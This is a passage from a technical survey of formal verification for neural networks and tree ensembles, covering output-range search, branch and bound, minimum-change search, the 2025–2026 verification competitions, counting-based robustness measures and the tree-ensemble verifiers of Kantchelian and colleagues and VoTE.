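with both inputs between 0 and 1. To find its maximum, Sherlock alternates between two steps:

1. **Local search.** Starting from some input, Sherlock notes which units are active and uses linear programming to find the highest output among inputs that activate the same units. It continues until it can't improve the output further.
2. **Global search.** Let u be the best output so far. Sherlock gives a mixed-integer solver the network's constraints together with y ≥ u + δ. If the solver finds an input, local search resumes from there. If it proves that none exists, u + δ is an upper bound.

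Suppose the search starts at (0.6, 0.2), where y = 0.4. Only the first unit is active in this region, so y = x₁ − x₂. Linear programming leads to (1, 0), where y = 1. With δ = 0.001, the solver then proves that no input gives y ≥ 1.001.

Local search alone can stop too early. If x₁ were at most 0.5, a search from (0.4, 0.2) would climb to (0.5, 0) and stop at y = 0.5, although (0, 1) gives y = 1. The solver would then find an input with y ≥ 0.501, perhaps (0.1, 0.9), and local search would climb from there to (0, 1). Each successful global search raises the best output by at least δ, so the process must end.

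Dutta and colleagues tested Sherlock on random networks with a 20-minute limit. With ten inputs and 250 hidden units, it solved 99 of 100 networks when about 5% of the weights were non-zero, eight when 20% were, and none when half were. Trained networks could be easier; Sherlock took just under ten minutes on one with two inputs and 1,500 units. It beat Reluplex throughout, but Reluplex returns only yes or no, so Dutta and colleagues had to query it repeatedly to narrow down each range. Many Reluplex runs also ended in solver errors.

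Output ranges are useful for controllers. For a network with 500 hidden units that steers a simulated system, Sherlock showed that the control signal stays between about −2.69 and 3.00. Ranges can also prove that a classifier's label can't change. Dutta and colleagues let a block of 5 by 10 pixels vary in an image of the digit 5. The score for "5" stayed above 9.6 and no other score exceeded 5.71, so the label was always "5".

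But overlapping ranges are inconclusive. Dutta and colleagues write that a label is possible exactly when the separate ranges allow it to have the highest score, but the ranges can also allow a label that no input produces. Suppose two scores are x and x + 0.1, with x between 0 and 1. Their ranges overlap almost completely, yet the second score is always higher. Finding the range of the difference between the scores avoids the problem.

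A solver can also maximise and minimise the output directly. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) does this for networks whose weights are intervals. Dutta and colleagues warn that solving the whole problem at once can take a lot of computation, so they start with local search. *A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* (2024) uses a global search method designed to escape local optima. A search that just tries inputs gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

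### Branch and bound

To prove that y never reaches 1.001, the solver has to cover infinitely many inputs. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a range through each operation in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide, because the two units can't both output 1 for the same input.

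Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ fixes this:

| Case | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Range of y | Range if also x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0 | x₂ − x₁ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |

The true range is 0 to 1. The last column adds a constraint that links the inputs. In the first case, x₁ − x₂ can't exceed x₁ + x₂, since x₂ is not negative, so y is at most 0.5, which it reaches at (0.5, 0). The second case is the same with the inputs swapped. Linear programming finds both maxima.

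Branch and bound applies this idea to a whole network. To check whether y can reach some value v, it keeps a list of unsettled regions, starting with the full set of inputs. For each region, it calculates an upper bound on y. If the bound is below v, it discards the region. If it finds an input in the region where y is at least v, it stops and reports that input. Otherwise it splits the region and adds the parts to the list. To find a maximum instead, it compares each bound with the best output found so far.

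For a ReLU network, a region needs no more splits once each unit is either active for every input in the region or inactive for every input, because linear programming can then settle the region exactly. The method is therefore complete, although it may have to examine up to 2ⁿ such regions. Units that are already fixed in this way never need a split there, so the running time depends heavily on how many units are not fixed.

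Another option is to split the ranges of the inputs. In the example, halving both ranges gives four squares, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 on each. Splitting on a ReLU took two regions instead of four. PyRAT, a verifier that came third in the 2026 neural network verification competition, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Linear bound propagation bounds each unit by linear functions, which preserve links between units that intervals lose. Write s for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. Then

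relu(s) ≤ (s + 1)/2 and relu(−s) ≤ (1 − s)/2.

Adding them cancels s and gives y ≤ 1, the exact maximum, without any split. With x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, these inequalities still give only y ≤ 1, so to get a tighter bound the verifier must either split or first work out that s now lies between −0.5 and 0.5. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many of the calculations in parallel on graphics processors.

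### Searching for the minimum change required

A solver can also find r(x), the fewest features of x that must change before its label does. For binary features, let dᵢ be 1 if feature i of a candidate x′ differs from its value in x, and 0 otherwise. We then add two constraints to the encoding of the classifier:

d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ k and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

A mixed-integer solver can handle the sum directly, and a SAT solver can use the same sequential counter that encodes a binarized unit. For features with a continuous range, one more inequality per feature forces dᵢ to be 1 whenever the feature changes. The method also works for other classifiers that a solver can encode, including tree ensembles.

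The neuron's rule is equivalent to A + B − C ≥ 1, so it rejects an instance when A + B − C ≤ 0. Reaching (A, B, C) from (1, 1, 0) takes (1 − A) + (1 − B) + C changes. This equals 2 − (A + B − C), so it is at least 2 for any rejected instance. The solver therefore finds no solution with k = 1, but with k = 2 it can return (0, 0, 0). This gives r(x) = 2, which matches the table of all eight instances.

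If k changes are enough to flip a label, any larger limit is also enough, so we can search for the smallest k by halving. With 256 features, we first try k = 128. If the solver finds an instance with a different label, we try 64, and if it proves none exists, we try 192. Eight calls reduce 256 possible values to one, provided some input gets a different label. One extra call with k = 256 checks this. Dutta and colleagues used the same halving strategy to get output ranges from Reluplex.

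Each solution can shorten the search further. If the solver is allowed 128 changes but returns an instance with only 20, then r(x) is at most 20. Counting up from k = 1 may be faster when the answer is small, as it often was for the digit networks of Shi and colleagues.

The number of calls is a poor guide to the total time, because some calls are harder than others. To answer "yes", the solver needs only one example, but to answer "no" it must rule out every way of changing up to k features. If the solver runs out of time, the completed calls still give bounds on r(x). For instance, if it has proved that three changes are not enough and found an example with seven, then r(x) is between 4 and 7.

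### Complete verifiers in the 2026 competition

The annual competition gives the broadest view of how far these methods have come. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. A year later, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 30 sets, with 3,618 queries to 553 networks. Some of the sets show the variety of networks and properties:

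| Problem set | Property | Parameters | Inputs | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | suitable advice in given encounters | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | output above or below a given number | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 |
| Collins Aerospace, remaining useful life | robustness, monotonicity, output range | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 |
| Power grid | limits on violations of grid constraints | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 |
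| Neural safety certificates | safety conditions over a whole state space | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 images | local robustness | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| VGGNet-16 images | local robustness | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGGNet-16 queries let only one pixel vary, and the lattice networks have only two inputs. The Relusplitter problem set contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more units that can be either active or inactive, which makes the same property harder to prove.

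The share of problems solved also depends on how the designers choose them. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a simple bounding method could already verify. A less selective test used six image classifiers trained with the aim of making robustness provable. With up to 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of 60,000 robustness queries, leaving 1.3% to 14.3% undecided depending on the network. For the hardest network, it proved robustness for 60.28% of test images and timed out on 14.33%, so the true share of robust images could be as high as 74.61%. These results may not hold for networks trained in the usual way.

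In 2026, vibecheck finished second. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines several known bounding techniques with branch and bound on graphics processors. SobolBox, which finished twelfth, estimates output ranges by sampling and optimisation. It can report that a property holds when the estimated range contains no violation, although its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound.

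In 2026, the organisers also required every counterexample's input to satisfy the query's constraints exactly. Earlier contests accepted inputs that broke the constraints by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside the permitted region. If rounding made the output miss its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but the organisers could not use that result to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

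The new query format allows a query to include several networks, or several copies of one network, and two new sets of ACAS Xu problems use only this format. All the competition's queries still have yes-or-no answers, so finding a minimum change takes a series of queries. None of the competition's problems involve counting the inputs that violate a property.

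## Counting inputs instead of finding one, from 2019

A counterexample proves that a classifier can fail, but it gives little idea of how often. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues compare two networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. For one patient with the disease, they let two of the measurements each take any of 33 values, which gives 1,089 possible inputs. Both networks misclassify some of these, so an ordinary verifier would report both as "not robust". But network A misclassifies 12 of the inputs and network B misclassifies 273.

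The comparison can also go the other way. Over 11 such sets of inputs, network A keeps the correct label for 90.4% of inputs on average and network B for 95.4%. The lowest figure for any set is 42.7% for A and 74.9% for B.

A counting query asks for

the number of inputs x with P(x) for which Q(f(x)) is false,

where P and Q are again the conditions on the input and the output. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, divide this number by the number of inputs that satisfy P and call the result the violation rate. They suggest using it to choose between networks that all have at least one counterexample, to guide training, and to estimate how likely a failure is.

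The minimum change required, r(x), can't replace a count of the nearby inputs that get a different label. Suppose an instance has ten binary features, all equal to 1. Classifier F changes its label when at least two features are 0, and classifier G changes its label whenever the first feature is 0. Then r(x) is 2 for F and 1 for G, so F looks more robust. But of the 176 inputs within three changes of the instance, F gives 165 a different label and G gives only 46 a different label.

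Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, draws the same contrast for classifiers with continuous inputs. The contrast matters for defences that classify an input by a vote over many randomly perturbed copies. For these defences, a classifier that mislabels fewer nearby inputs is the better choice, even if its nearest mislabelled input is closer than the other classifier's.

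### Averages and maxima from a compiled circuit

Shi and colleagues use counting to find a classifier's overall robustness, the mean of r(x) over all instances. With 256 binary features, there are too many instances to compute r(x) for each, so they build a series of successively smaller sets and count the members of each.

Let H₁ be the set of all accepted instances. To get H₂, remove every instance that one change can turn into a rejected one. To get H₃, remove from H₂ every instance that one change can take outside H₂, and so on. Hₖ then contains exactly the accepted instances that stay accepted after any k − 1 changes, which are those with r(x) ≥ k. A second run starts from the rejected instances. For the three-feature neuron, the two runs give these sets:

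| Set | Accepted instances (A, B, C) | Count | Rejected instances (A, B, C) | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | (0,1,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) | 4 | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) | 4 |
| H₂ | (1,1,0) | 1 | (0,0,1) | 1 |
| H₃ | none | 0 | none | 0 |

An instance with r(x) = 2 appears in both H₁ and H₂, so it adds 2 to the total count. In general, each instance adds r(x), so the total count is the sum of r(x) over all instances. Here the sum is 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10, and the mean is 10/8 = 1.25, as in the table of all eight instances. The index of the last nonempty set is the largest minimum change of any instance, which is 2.

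A compiled circuit lets us compute Hₖ from Hₖ₋₁ without listing instances. Setting a feature to 1 in the circuit for Hₖ₋₁ gives one smaller circuit, and setting it to 0 gives another. Joining the two with "and" keeps the instances that stay in the set whichever value the feature has. Joining the results for all features with "and" gives Hₖ. The long series of "and" steps can still make the circuit too large to finish building.

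Shi and colleagues ran the method on their two networks that distinguish handwritten ones from twos. The accuracies and test-image means from earlier are included for comparison.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the compiled diagram | 1,298 | 203 |
| Mean minimum change, all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 pixels | 3.62 pixels |
| Largest minimum change of any image | 27 pixels | 13 pixels |
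| Mean minimum change, test images | 4.47 pixels | 2.61 pixels |

The accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but network 1 needs more than three times as many changes as network 2 over all images and 1.7 times as many on the test images.

### Which inputs should count

The two means differ because they describe different kinds of images. An average over all 2²⁵⁶ images gives each image the same weight, which is like choosing the colour of every pixel by tossing a coin. Nearly all of these images look like television static, with between 96 and 160 white pixels scattered at random. Very few look like handwritten digits.

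The mean of 4.47 is therefore more useful to someone who wants to know how the network handles real digits. The mean of 11.77 correctly describes the function the network computes, but it would give a user too much confidence. Both means rank network 1 first, although the two rankings could differ for other networks.

One remedy is to weight each input by its probability. If the features are independent and we know how often each is 1, a decision diagram can add up these probabilities as easily as it counts instances. Suppose that in the neuron's real inputs, C is 1 nine times out of ten, while A and B are each 1 half the time. The node that tests C accepts with probability 0.1. The node that tests B accepts with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 after A = 1, and the one after A = 0 accepts with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The neuron therefore accepts 30% of its real inputs, although it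 accepts half of all instances.

But pixels in real images aren't independent, so inputs drawn with this simple weighting would still look like static rather than digits. Another remedy is to count only inputs close to a real one. This keeps the inputs realistic, but the result applies only near that real input.

### Approximate counting for binarized networks

Compilation gives exact counts but often fails on larger networks. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, accept a bounded error instead. Their tool, NPAQ, works on binarized networks and returns an estimate such that

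true count / (1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count

with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses ε and δ. Because the error is a factor, the guarantee is just as strong for rare events as for common ones.

NPAQ translates the network and the property into a logical formula and passes it to ApproxMC3, a program for approximate model counting. ApproxMC3 divides the solutions at random into many small groups, counts one group with a SAT solver, and multiplies by the number of groups. A random parity condition, such as "an odd number of A and C are 1", divides the inputs in half. For the neuron, two of the four accepted instances satisfy this condition, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and doubling gives the correct count of 4.

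Other conditions give less accurate estimates. Only one accepted instance has C = 1, which gives an estimate of 2, and three have an odd number of 1s, which gives 6. The counter therefore repeats the process with new random conditions and takes the median of the estimates. Using m conditions creates 2ᵐ groups, so the solver can list the solutions in one group even when the total is extremely large.

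The translation into a formula introduces helper variables, which can make the count wrong. In one of Baluta and colleagues' examples, part of a formula requires x₁ and x₃ to both be 1. Only one pair of inputs satisfies this, but the formula has two solutions because it leaves a helper variable free to be 0 or 1. An ordinary solver would still give the right yes-or-no answer, but a counter would report twice the true number. Baluta and colleagues prove that their translation gives the right count if the counter treats solutions with the same inputs as one.

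The evaluation of NPAQ covered 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. NPAQ answered 97.1% of 1,056 queries within 24 hours each, and 27 of the 31 failures involved the deepest network design. The tests used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so each estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. Tighter settings took much longer. For one query, reducing ε to 0.1 increased the running time from about 20 minutes to almost nine hours.

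**Robustness.** The first study used 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white images of digits and counted the misclassified images near each of 30 test images. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units misclassified an average of 561 (11.1%) of the 5,051 images that differed from a test image by at most two pixels, and 22.3% of the images that differed by exactly five. The most accurate of the four designs misclassified 38.7% at five pixels, but that average covers only 13 test images because NPAQ ran out of time on the other 17.

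Baluta and colleagues also retrained the networks on misclassified images, a common defence. In 11 of 16 cases, the retrained network misclassified more images within two changes than the original network did. They argue that this supports an earlier claim that plain binarized networks can be more robust than retrained ones.

The guarantee alone doesn't prove this ranking. If two networks have equal true counts, an error of up to a factor of 1.8 in each direction allows their estimates to differ by a factor of up to 3.24, and none of the retrained networks' averages differed from the original's by more than a factor of 1.9. The actual errors were probably much smaller, because changing ε on three other queries changed the estimates by at most about 10%.

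In a trojan attack, someone trains a network to give a chosen label to any image that contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Attackers usually measure success on test images with the trigger added. Baluta and colleagues instead estimated the share of all images containing the trigger that get the chosen label. For one network, the attack worked on 77.7% of the test images but on only 0.19% of all images with the trigger. For another, the figures were 74.2% and 70.3%.

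The researchers saved three versions of each trojaned network during training and compared which version each of the two measures ranked as most effective. The top-ranked version was the same for only 10 of 20 networks. An attacker who plans to use ordinary images would still have good reason to prefer the test score, since most of the other images are random noise.

The third study examined fairness in networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ counted how often changing only one sensitive feature changes the prediction. On average, this happened for 19% of all possible inputs. In one network, changing "female" to "male" raised the predicted income for 9.1% of inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. In another network trained on the same data, the same change raised the predicted income for 5.8% of inputs and lowered it for 10.2%.

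The counts show which direction of error is more common, whereas a single counterexample of each kind would have shown only that both networks can err in both directions. The counts exclude codes that stand for no category, such as the three unused values when three bits encode five categories of race, but they include combinations of age, education and occupation that no real person has. Baluta and colleagues list weighted counting as a possible extension.

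### Exact counts for quantized networks

Many small devices run quantized networks, which store every value with a small, fixed number of digits. Downing and colleagues' tool, VerQ2, counts the inputs that such networks misclassify. In their tests, each value has eight bits, four after the binary point, so it is a multiple of 1/16. A measurement between −1 and 1 can take 33 values, and two measurements give 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible inputs.

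VerQ2 follows the network's calculation one unit at a time. A hidden unit's output can be 0, the largest number the format can store, or something in between. For each case, the tool uses an SMT solver to check whether any permitted input produces it, and drops the case if none does. Every input follows exactly one complete path through these cases, so the tool can count the misclassified inputs on each path and add up the results. Its constraints include the rounding after every multiplication, so the counts apply to the network as it runs on the device.

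To count the misclassified inputs on a path, VerQ2 has the solver find one, excludes it, and repeats until none are left. This works well when misclassified inputs are rare. Downing and colleagues also tried two counters that avoid listing solutions, but both failed to solve simple path constraints within an hour. If VerQ2 runs out of time, the number of inputs it has found is still a guaranteed lower bound on the count.

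Downing and colleagues ran 160 tests on networks for the Parkinson's data, letting 11 of the 22 measurements vary within a radius of 0.2. With a 30-minute limit, VerQ2 gave exact counts in 119 tests. These took about a minute on average, while running the network on every input would have taken an estimated 22 hours or more. However, 114 of the 119 counts were zero, which an ordinary verifier could also have established. VerQ2's advantage was clearer in a test where it found exactly 374 misclassified inputs among 2,951,578,112.

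### Repeated halving for ReLU networks

Marzari and colleagues count violations in ordinary ReLU networks by calling a yes-or-no verifier many times. For each region of inputs, they ask whether any input violates the property and whether any input satisfies it. If either answer is no, the whole region is settled. If both are yes, they cut the region in half and repeat both questions for each half.

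In the paper's example, a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the property requires its output to be at least 0. With inputs rounded to two decimal places, there are 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible input pairs, and 8,951 of them (87.7%) violate the property.

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, an exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. For five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours. Marzari and colleagues therefore developed a randomised method, CountingProVe, which follows only one branch of the halving at a time:

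1. Sample some violating inputs in the current region, and cut the region at their median value for one feature. This puts roughly half of the violations on each side.
2. Toss a coin to decide which side to keep. Repeat until an exact count of the remaining region is quick.
3. After s cuts, multiply the number of violations left by 2ˢ, and then lower the result slightly, by a factor of 2^β.

Each violating input survives a cut with probability 1/2, whichever side it is on, so it survives all s cuts with probability 1/2ˢ. Multiplying the number of survivors by 2ˢ therefore gives the right count on average, even if the cuts are badly placed. A single estimate can still be far off, and the last adjustment is meant to provide a guarantee.

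The guarantee comes from Markov's inequality, which states that a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. After the adjustment, the average estimate is the true number divided by 2^β, so an estimate exceeds the true number with probability at most 1/2^β. Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02, which gives a limit of about 98.6%. That is almost useless for one estimate, but they make 350 and keep the smallest. The chance that all 350 are too high is at most 0.986³⁵⁰, or about 0.8%, so the smallest is a valid lower bound with probability above 99%.

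The same method, applied to the inputs that satisfy the property, gives an upper bound on violations. Poorly placed cuts make the bounds looser but not less reliable. Since each bound can fail separately, the chance that both are right is at least 98.4%.

The method made it possible to estimate violation rates for the ACAS Xu networks. Marzari and colleagues chose the property for which Katz and colleagues had found counterexamples in nearly every network they tried. It states that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. After about four hours per network, CountingProVe gave these bounds:

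| ACAS Xu network | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.45% | 5.01% |
| 2.3 | 1.23% | 4.21% |
| 2.4 | 0.74% | 3.43% |
| 2.5 | 1.67% | 4.10% |
| 2.7 | 2.35% | 5.22% |

The bounds show that violations are not isolated points, which a single counterexample could not establish. But they don't show which network is safest, because the bounds for all five include every rate between 2.35% and 3.43%.

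### Bounding a probability from both sides

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) combines branch and bound with a probability distribution over the inputs. Its algorithm, PV, continues past the first counterexample, where an ordinary verifier would stop, and records the total probability of the inputs it has proven to satisfy the property and of those it has proven to violate it.

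PV starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1 on the probability of the property. It picks the unsettled box of inputs with the largest probability and bounds the network's output on it. If every input in the box satisfies the property, PV adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If every input violates it, PV subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. Otherwise it splits the box in two.

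Take again the network y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁), now with both inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ask how likely it is that y is at least 0.45. The output is the distance between x₁ and x₂, so the exact answer is 0.55² = 0.3025. If we divide the square of inputs into equal boxes and use the best possible bounds on y in each, the results are:

| Boxes | Satisfy the property | Violate it | Unsettled | Bounds on the probability |
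|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 0.125 to 0.750 |
| 8 × 8 | 12 | 34 | 18 | 0.188 to 0.469 |
| 16 × 16 | 56 | 166 | 34 | 0.219 to 0.352 |

The unsettled boxes all lie along the two lines where y = 0.45. PV saves work by splitting only those boxes. Problems with many input dimensions remain difficult because the boundary can pass through a huge number of boxes.

The boxes also show where the failures are. The preimage of a property is the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy it. The boxes that satisfy the property lie entirely inside this preimage, and adding the unsettled boxes gives a region that must contain all of it. Marzari and colleagues suggest, among other applications, using such a map to block a system's unsafe actions. Other methods divide the inputs into polytopes, shapes with flat sides that may be slanted, which can follow a slanted boundary more closely than boxes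 can. Boetius and colleagues prefer boxes because their probabilities are easy to compute.

The algorithm accepts many distributions besides the uniform one, including Bayesian networks and mixtures of simpler distributions. It can therefore give realistic inputs more weight if someone has a good model of them. If the model is poor, the proof is still correct for the modeled distribution, but that distribution may not match any real population.

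PV can also check properties that combine several probabilities. For example, a common fairness test requires the acceptance rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 80% of the rate for an advantaged group. Suppose PV has shown that the first rate is between 0.30 and 0.34 and the second is between 0.35 and 0.36. Their ratio is then at least 0.30/0.36 = 0.83, so the network passes, and PV can stop without finding either rate exactly.

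In a robustness study of ACAS Xu, PV took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool called SpaceScanner. It also took less than a minute on fairness problems that the tool FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. Unlike CountingProVe's bounds, PV's bounds have no chance of being wrong in principle. In practice, Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in the probability calculations, though they note that one could extend the method to do so. PV is guaranteed to finish unless the quantity is exactly at the limit. If the ratio in the fairness test were exactly 0.8, for example, the bounds could keep getting closer to 0.8 without PV ever determining whether the classifier passes.

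### What plain sampling can do

The simplest way to estimate a violation rate is to draw inputs at random, run the classifier on each and record the share that violate the property. Let p be the true rate and p̂ the share in a sample of n independent inputs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ t is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, we set t = 0.01 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.01:

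2e^(−0.0002n) ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(200) / 0.0002 ≈ 26,492.

About 26,500 samples are therefore enough. The number doesn't depend on the classifier's type, size or number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, while raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only about 43% more.

CountingProVe's intervals for ACAS Xu are between 2.4 and 4.6 percentage points wide and took about four hours each. Sampling takes seconds to run a network with 300 ReLUs 26,500 times, which gives an interval 2 points wide with 99% confidence. Both guarantees are probabilistic, so plain sampling is the better choice for violation rates of a few percent.

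Sampling can also avoid unrealistic inputs. If the records are drawn at random from real use, the guarantee applies to real use, and nobody has to specify the input distribution. Shi and colleagues' mean of 4.47 pixels over test images is an estimate of this kind.

Sampling works poorly when failures are rare. An error of 0.01 is too large to be useful if the true rate is one in a million, and 26,500 samples would then miss every failure about 97% of the time. In VerQ2's case of 374 misclassified inputs among almost three billion, that many samples would have about a 0.3% chance of including even one. Finding one with 99% confidence would take roughly 36 million samples. NPAQ avoids this difficulty because the SAT solver searches for the misclassified inputs instead of relying on chance to find them.

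Downing and colleagues compared VerQ2 with Provero, a sampling method that tests whether a violation rate is above or below a threshold. Where VerQ2 found an exact count, 30 minutes of sampling still left a range about 0.002 wide on average, and that range was correct only with high probability. In the 41 tests that VerQ2 could not finish, sampling gave a tighter upper limit on the share of correctly classified inputs, by 0.056 on average, but only VerQ2's limit was certain.

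Random sampling cannot prove that a count is zero unless it covers every input. If a fraction p of inputs fail, n random samples all miss the failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is positive for any p below 1. After 26,500 samples without a failure, we can say with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.017%. For Shi and colleagues' digit images, 0.017% of all inputs is still about 2 × 10⁷³ images. To rule out every failure, a verifier has to prove that no counterexample exists.

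## General-purpose verifiers for tree ensembles, 2016 to 2026

Many classifiers in use are built from decision trees instead of neurons. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether a person's age is below 40, until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint that holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and compares the total with a threshold. In a random forest, each tree learns from a random part of the training data, and the ensemble averages the trees' outputs. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

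Devos and colleagues use two small trees as an example. Tree 1 outputs 1 if A₁ is below 5, and 2 otherwise. Tree 2 outputs 5 if A₂ is false. If A₂ is true, it outputs 3 when A₁ is below 3, and 4 otherwise.

| A₁ | A₂ | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 3 | true | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 up to 5 | true | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 or more | true | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| below 5 | false | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 or more | false | 2 | 5 | 7 |

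Five rows cover all of the infinitely many values A₁ can take, because the total changes only when A₁ crosses a threshold. Each row is a box, meaning a range of values for each feature, and the output is constant inside it. One tree has two leaves and the other has three, which gives six combinations. One of these, 2 + 3, has no row because A₁ would have to be both at least 5 and below 3.

A verifier for tree ensembles therefore has to search over combinations of compatible leaves, one from each tree. This is difficult because there can be so many combinations. Ten trees with 64 leaves each have 64¹⁰, or about 10¹⁸, before we discard the incompatible ones.

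### Minimum changes by integer programming

In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, presented at a conference in 2016, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) prove that this search is hard in general. Even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete, meaning it is NP-hard but a proposed answer is quick to check. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses that each join three true-or-false conditions with "or".

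Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if at least one of the clause's three conditions holds, and minus the number of clauses if all three fail. With 13 clauses, an assignment that satisfies them all scores 13. If even one clause fails, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. A positive score is therefore possible exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

This is a worst-case result, and the ensembles that people actually train may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues look for the nearest differently labelled input by translating the ensemble into a mixed-integer program. For the two-tree example, let p be 1 when A₁ < 3, q be 1 when A₁ < 5, and t be 1 when A₂ is true. Each leaf also gets a variable that is 1 when the input reaches it. If we number these variables by the leaves' outputs, the constraints are:

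p ≤ q

a₁ + a₂ = 1,  a₁ = q

b₃ + b₄ + b₅ = 1,  b₃ + b₄ = t,  b₃ ≤ p ≤ 1 − b₄

score = a₁ + 2a₂ + 3b₃ + 4b₄ + 5b₅

The first line holds because any number below 3 is also below 5. The other constraints select exactly one leaf in each tree and make it agree with the tests. Unlike the mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU, this encoding needs no large constant M, so it avoids the loose relaxations that a badly chosen M causes.

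Suppose the label changes when the score reaches 7. The instance with A₁ = 1 and A₂ true scores 4. The solver finds the fewest features that must change by minimising (1 − p) + (1 − t). A score of 7 requires a₂ = 1 and b₅ = 1. Setting a₂ = 1 makes q, and so p, equal to 0, and setting b₅ = 1 makes t equal to 0. Both features must therefore change, so r(x) = 2.

The same encoding can minimise other distances, such as the total change or the largest single change. It can also weight features differently, for instance when an attacker finds some harder to alter than others.

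Kantchelian and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that tell handwritten twos from sixes, using 100 images that every classifier labelled correctly. The boosted ensemble had 1,000 trees and the random forest had 80. Both misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, but they ranked as the least robust classifiers under all four distances tested. The minimum changes were exact for the tree ensembles and the linear classifiers. For a neural network and a support vector machine, the researchers used heuristic searches that can overestimate the minimum but never underestimate it, so the ranking against those two is not proven.

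They then trained a boosted ensemble to be more robust by adding images with up to 28 changed pixels in every round. It misclassified 0.20% of test images and appeared to require more pixel changes to fool than any other classifier in the study, although it became more sensitive to changes measured by the other three distances. The solver had not finished searching for an exact minimum after a day, so the evidence for this improvement comes from the best attacks found, not from proofs.

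### Listing every region of constant output

Another approach is to build the table of boxes and check each row. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) describes VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), a tool that goes through the trees in order and narrows the box at each test. When a box becomes empty, VoTE abandons that combination and everything that would follow from it. At each test, it first explores the side that contains fewer points, which tends to reveal empty boxes earlier.

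For each remaining box, VoTE passes the inputs and their output to a property checker. Users can write their own checkers, so the tool can verify properties other than robustness. VoTE stops at the first violation and reports the box as a counterexample.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tested VoTE on ensembles that predict from six measurements whether two vehicles will collide. They checked whether changing each measurement by up to 0.05, on scales at most 2 wide, could alter the label. These are the results for four ensembles of 25 trees on 3,000 test cases:

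| Ensemble | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Robust test cases | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 s |
| Random forest | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 s |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 93.8% | 40.4% | 2 s |
| Gradient boosting | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 511 s |

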